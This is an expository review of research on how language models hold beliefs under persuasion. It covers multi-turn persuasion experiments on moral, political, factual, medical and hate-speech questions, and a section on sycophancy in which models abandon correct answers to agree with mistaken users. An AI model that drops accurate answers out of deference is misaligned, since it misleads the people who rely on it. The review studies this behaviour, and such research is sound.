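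The method Dies and colleagues used would suit everyday beliefs, though they did not test any. An experimenter could match everyday and theoretical statements on both probability and stability. If the everyday statements still moved less, that would be evidence that they form a separate stratum. If both kinds moved equally, stability would be enough to explain any extra resistance the everyday statements showed before matching.

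### Moral and political positions

Geng and colleagues studied models' opinions on moral and safety questions by having one model try to persuade another over ten rounds. They used 30 dilemmas based on principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice* and 30 requests that one model had accepted and another had refused. For political questions, they had models read texts of up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures and then answer 51 survey questions. They also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position. The table shows the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

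| Model | Answers, after persuasion on moral and safety questions | Actions, after the same persuasion | Answers, after political reading | Actions, after the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7 | 43.3 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.2 | 37.8 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

All four models changed more answers on moral and safety questions than on political ones, but this does not mean that their political positions were firmer. The models faced ten rounds of persuasion on the moral and safety questions, which is stronger pressure than the political test, where they read a book that may barely mention the question. Models also often disagree on the moral and safety questions used, so the models were probably unsure about many of them to begin with.

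As in the debates described earlier, persuasion changed GPT-5's answers more than its actions, and Claude 4 Sonnet's actions more than its answers. These rates do not measure how often both changed on the same question. GPT-5's two rates in the debates add up to less than 100%, so it could have changed its answers on one set of questions and its actions on a completely different set.

Most changes in answers came in the early rounds, but actions continued to change as the conversation went on. An experimenter who stopped after two rounds might conclude that a model says it has changed its mind but acts as before, while one who continued for ten rounds could find a much smaller gap between answers and actions. The persuader's technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy, significantly affected the answers of GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet but not their actions.

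Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models were responding to what the texts said about each question. In a smaller experiment with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers, and it still changed 90% when the researchers blanked out the 100 sentences most closely related to the question. When they gave it only the ten most closely related sentences, it changed 76.7%. Passages on the topic were therefore enough to produce most of the effect, but the effect also occurred without them. A long text with a consistent outlook seems to have been enough to shift the model's answers toward that outlook, much as fine-tuning on dry economics answers changed models' views about criminal justice.

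If models mostly pick up a writer's outlook, political texts should do little to shift everyday beliefs, because writers of every political outlook share them. A fairer test would use a long fantasy novel in which unsupported objects float. After reading it, the model could plan how to carry a tray of glasses across an ordinary kitchen. If the plan took no care to keep the tray level, the novel would have changed more than how the model talks.

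### General facts, medical findings and hate speech

Comparing kinds of belief requires putting the same pressure on the same models, which few researchers have done. According to *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), studies of how easily models are persuaded have typically covered either moral and policy questions or factual ones.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) comes closest to comparing everyday beliefs with theoretical ones. The researchers used 420 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, 368 about medical research and 448 about whether a piece of text was hateful, which is a more subjective judgment. GPT-4o wrote messages arguing for the wrong answer through repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each of four messages, the researchers asked the model being tested for a plain yes or no, and kept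 this exchange out of the conversation so that it could not affect the next turn.

They defined robustness as 100 minus the percentage of questions on which the model began with the right answer and switched to the wrong one by the fourth message. The table gives the results for conversations with no additional persuasive tactics.

| Model | General facts | Medical research | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
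| GPT-4o mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Average | 43.5 | 18.0 | 37.7 |

On average, the models defended general facts slightly better than judgments about hate speech, but this varied by model. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were much firmer about facts, while Mistral 7B was much firmer about hate speech. In the other three models, the gap was less than 5 points. These results don't show a general rule that subjective judgments are easier or harder to change than facts.

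The medical result is more consistent. All six models changed their medical answers more readily than their answers about general facts, and the gap was more than 25 points in four of them. This would be expected if models held specialised knowledge less firmly than common knowledge. But general knowledge is still not the same as everyday belief, and many medical findings have plausible alternatives. For example, it is easy to imagine that a treatment helps a little more or less than it does.

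Huang and colleagues partly matched the questions for plausibility by keeping only those that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. This helps, but the wrong answers can still differ widely in plausibility. On the scale of implausibility used earlier, a wrong answer with a probability of 5% scores 3.0 and one with a probability of 0.001% scores 11.5, and both would pass the filter. The six models they tested may also have been less sure of the medical answers than GPT-4o was.

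The order could reverse when the researchers changed how they asked for the answer. When they also asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 5, Qwen 2.5 7B's robustness on hate speech fell from 61.1 to 4.9, while its robustness on general facts fell only from 57.9 to 52.9. Its judgments about hate speech went from its firmest to its weakest. GPT-4o mini showed a milder version of this pattern, falling 25.8 points on hate speech and 1.1 on general facts. Llama 3.2 3B instead became firmer about hate speech. These results favour the hypothesis that no ordering by kind of belief holds across methods, at least for models of this size.

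Judgments about hate speech are also an imperfect substitute for contested opinions. Huang and colleagues treated the dataset's label for each text as the right answer, but a question about banning single-use plastics has no answer key.

*To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (2026) describes another experiment that used both subjective claims and misinformation. Models changed how far they agreed with each, and the shifts grew over several turns. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues used misleading persuasion on knowledge questions and safety questions. By the end, GPT-4o's accuracy on the knowledge questions, which came from a difficult exam called MMLU-Pro, was only 27.32%. But safety questions test whether a model follows a rule, and a model can break a rule without changing its beliefs.

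Four messages may also be too few. In *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, using 100 questions with false assumptions and 100 unethical requests. The tested models gave in more often as the pressure continued. If everyday beliefs and theories both survive four turns, any difference between them might appear only after ten or twenty.

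### Agreement without belief

The main difficulty with all these experiments is that a model can give in because it defers to the user, not because it finds the argument convincing. Researchers call this sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), when a user stated a wrong opinion without arguing for it, models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across models.

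The user's stated level of expertise changed the rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. This suggests that the models weren't treating the user's opinion as evidence, because an expert's opinion should then have counted for more than a beginner's. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, also found that expertise mattered little, in tests of 14 models on 42,000 factual questions. It mattered less than how confidently the user stated the opinion, whom the user attributed it to, and whether the user presented it as one that the model shared.

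A user's credentials seem to have little effect on how models respond to any factual question, which makes it harder to test Sperber's idea that theories depend on their sources and everyday beliefs do not. If a user who claims to be a physicist denied the inverse-square law, and the model gave in no more readily than it does to anyone else, that would be only weak evidence that the model's belief in the law doesn't depend on its source.

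Deference to users seems to be partly separate from knowledge inside the network. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that disabling certain attention heads (small components that move information between words) greatly reduced agreement with mistaken users but left factual accuracy largely intact. These heads carried the user's opinion regardless of phrasing, as long as it indicated which answer the user preferred. A model that agrees with a mistaken user because of these heads may still have the right answer stored in a usable form.

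Instructions can also change how readily a model gives in. Huang and colleagues told models to maintain correct answers even against persuasive arguments. On a sample that included their other persuasive tactics, this raised GPT-4o mini's robustness from 60.1 to 95.0 and Mistral 7B's from 35.7 to 72.1, but Qwen 2.5 7B's barely changed, from 39.2 to 41.8. Since the instruction taught the models nothing about medicine or general knowledge, most of what the original test measured in GPT-4o mini must have been its tendency to go along with the persuader.

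In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) gave models a position on an ethical case in the prompt, told them how open-minded to be on a five-level scale, and presented an opposing argument. Models told to be more open-minded changed their position more often, whether the opposing argument had won or lost when people debated the case. The instruction seems to have made the models more willing to change their answers in general, not just better at recognising good arguments.

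Deference does not always spoil a comparison between two kinds of belief. As a rough model, suppose that

resistance observed = firmness of the belief + protection of the topic − deference to the user

where protection means any training that makes the model defend a particular topic. Suppose, too, that the belief that cups fall has a firmness of 5, the inverse-square law has a firmness of 3, and the model's deference is 2 for both. With no protection, the observed resistances are 3 and 1. Both are too low, but the difference between them is still 2, so the experimenter would reach the right conclusion about which belief is firmer.

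This fails if the model gives in to everything. Llama 3.2 3B's robustness was below 5 on all three kinds of question, which is too low to show a difference between them. It also fails if deference varies with the subject. A model might reasonably defer more when a user says a joke is offensive than when the user says Oslo is in Sweden, because the user's reaction is part of what makes a joke offensive. Opinions would then seem less firm than facts even if the model held both equally firmly.

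One check is to challenge the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. If mild disagreement makes a model correct a wrong answer about electrons just as often as it makes it abandon a right one, its answers are following the user's opinion. Seo and colleagues found that larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions but no better at correcting their own mistakes. Resistance to a false claim may therefore reflect a general tendency to keep the same answer rather than confidence in that answer.

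### Topics that developers may protect

Protection is harder to deal with than deference because it is likely to differ between the claims that an experimenter wants to compare. Developers have good reason to train models to reject familiar conspiracy theories, such as that the Earth is flat or that the Moon landing was faked. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* suggests such training as a reason why models kept their beliefs about the shape of the Earth longer than their beliefs about the capital of Spain. Developers also train models heavily on mathematics, which may help explain why beliefs about arithmetic lasted longest.

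The difference between the study's two rounds is further evidence of protection. Several flagship models released within months of the first round resisted the appeals to trust that had worked on earlier models. The amount of text stating that Madrid is the capital of Spain can hardly have changed much in that time, so the new resistance probably came from how developers trained the models to handle pressure. The researchers also think better safeguards are the likelier explanation, but they could not confirm this without access to details of the training. Huang and colleagues similarly suspect that safety training made GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 7B hold firm on hate speech.

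Everyday beliefs may get little of this protection. Users often argue with chatbots about evolution and vaccines, but rarely about whether dropped cups fall, so developers have little reason to train a model to insist that they do. An assistant might then defend evolution at length but give up the belief about cups after a few turns, even if pretraining had made the belief about cups firmer. An experiment on contested opinions has the opposite problem, since a model trained to stay neutral about plastics may never state an opinion that anyone could argue it out of.

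Claims that developers are unlikely to have thought about would be safer choices. Two examples are that a wet towel weighs more than a dry one and that sound travels faster in water than in air, since hardly anyone campaigns against either. People learn the first from doing laundry and usually learn the second at school, so the pair would also suit a comparison of everyday and theoretical beliefs, if their denials were equally implausible to the model.

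Another option is to test a model before its developers have trained it to be an assistant. Dies and colleagues measured stability in such versions of their models and found broadly the same pattern across cities, drugs and words. The later training usually made beliefs more stable, but the effect varied between models and subjects, and sometimes it made them less stable. At least for those three subjects, the differences in stability seem to come mostly from pretraining. Dies and colleagues ran their conversational test only on the finished assistants, so it is unclear whether pretraining also explains why some beliefs moved further than others under challenge.
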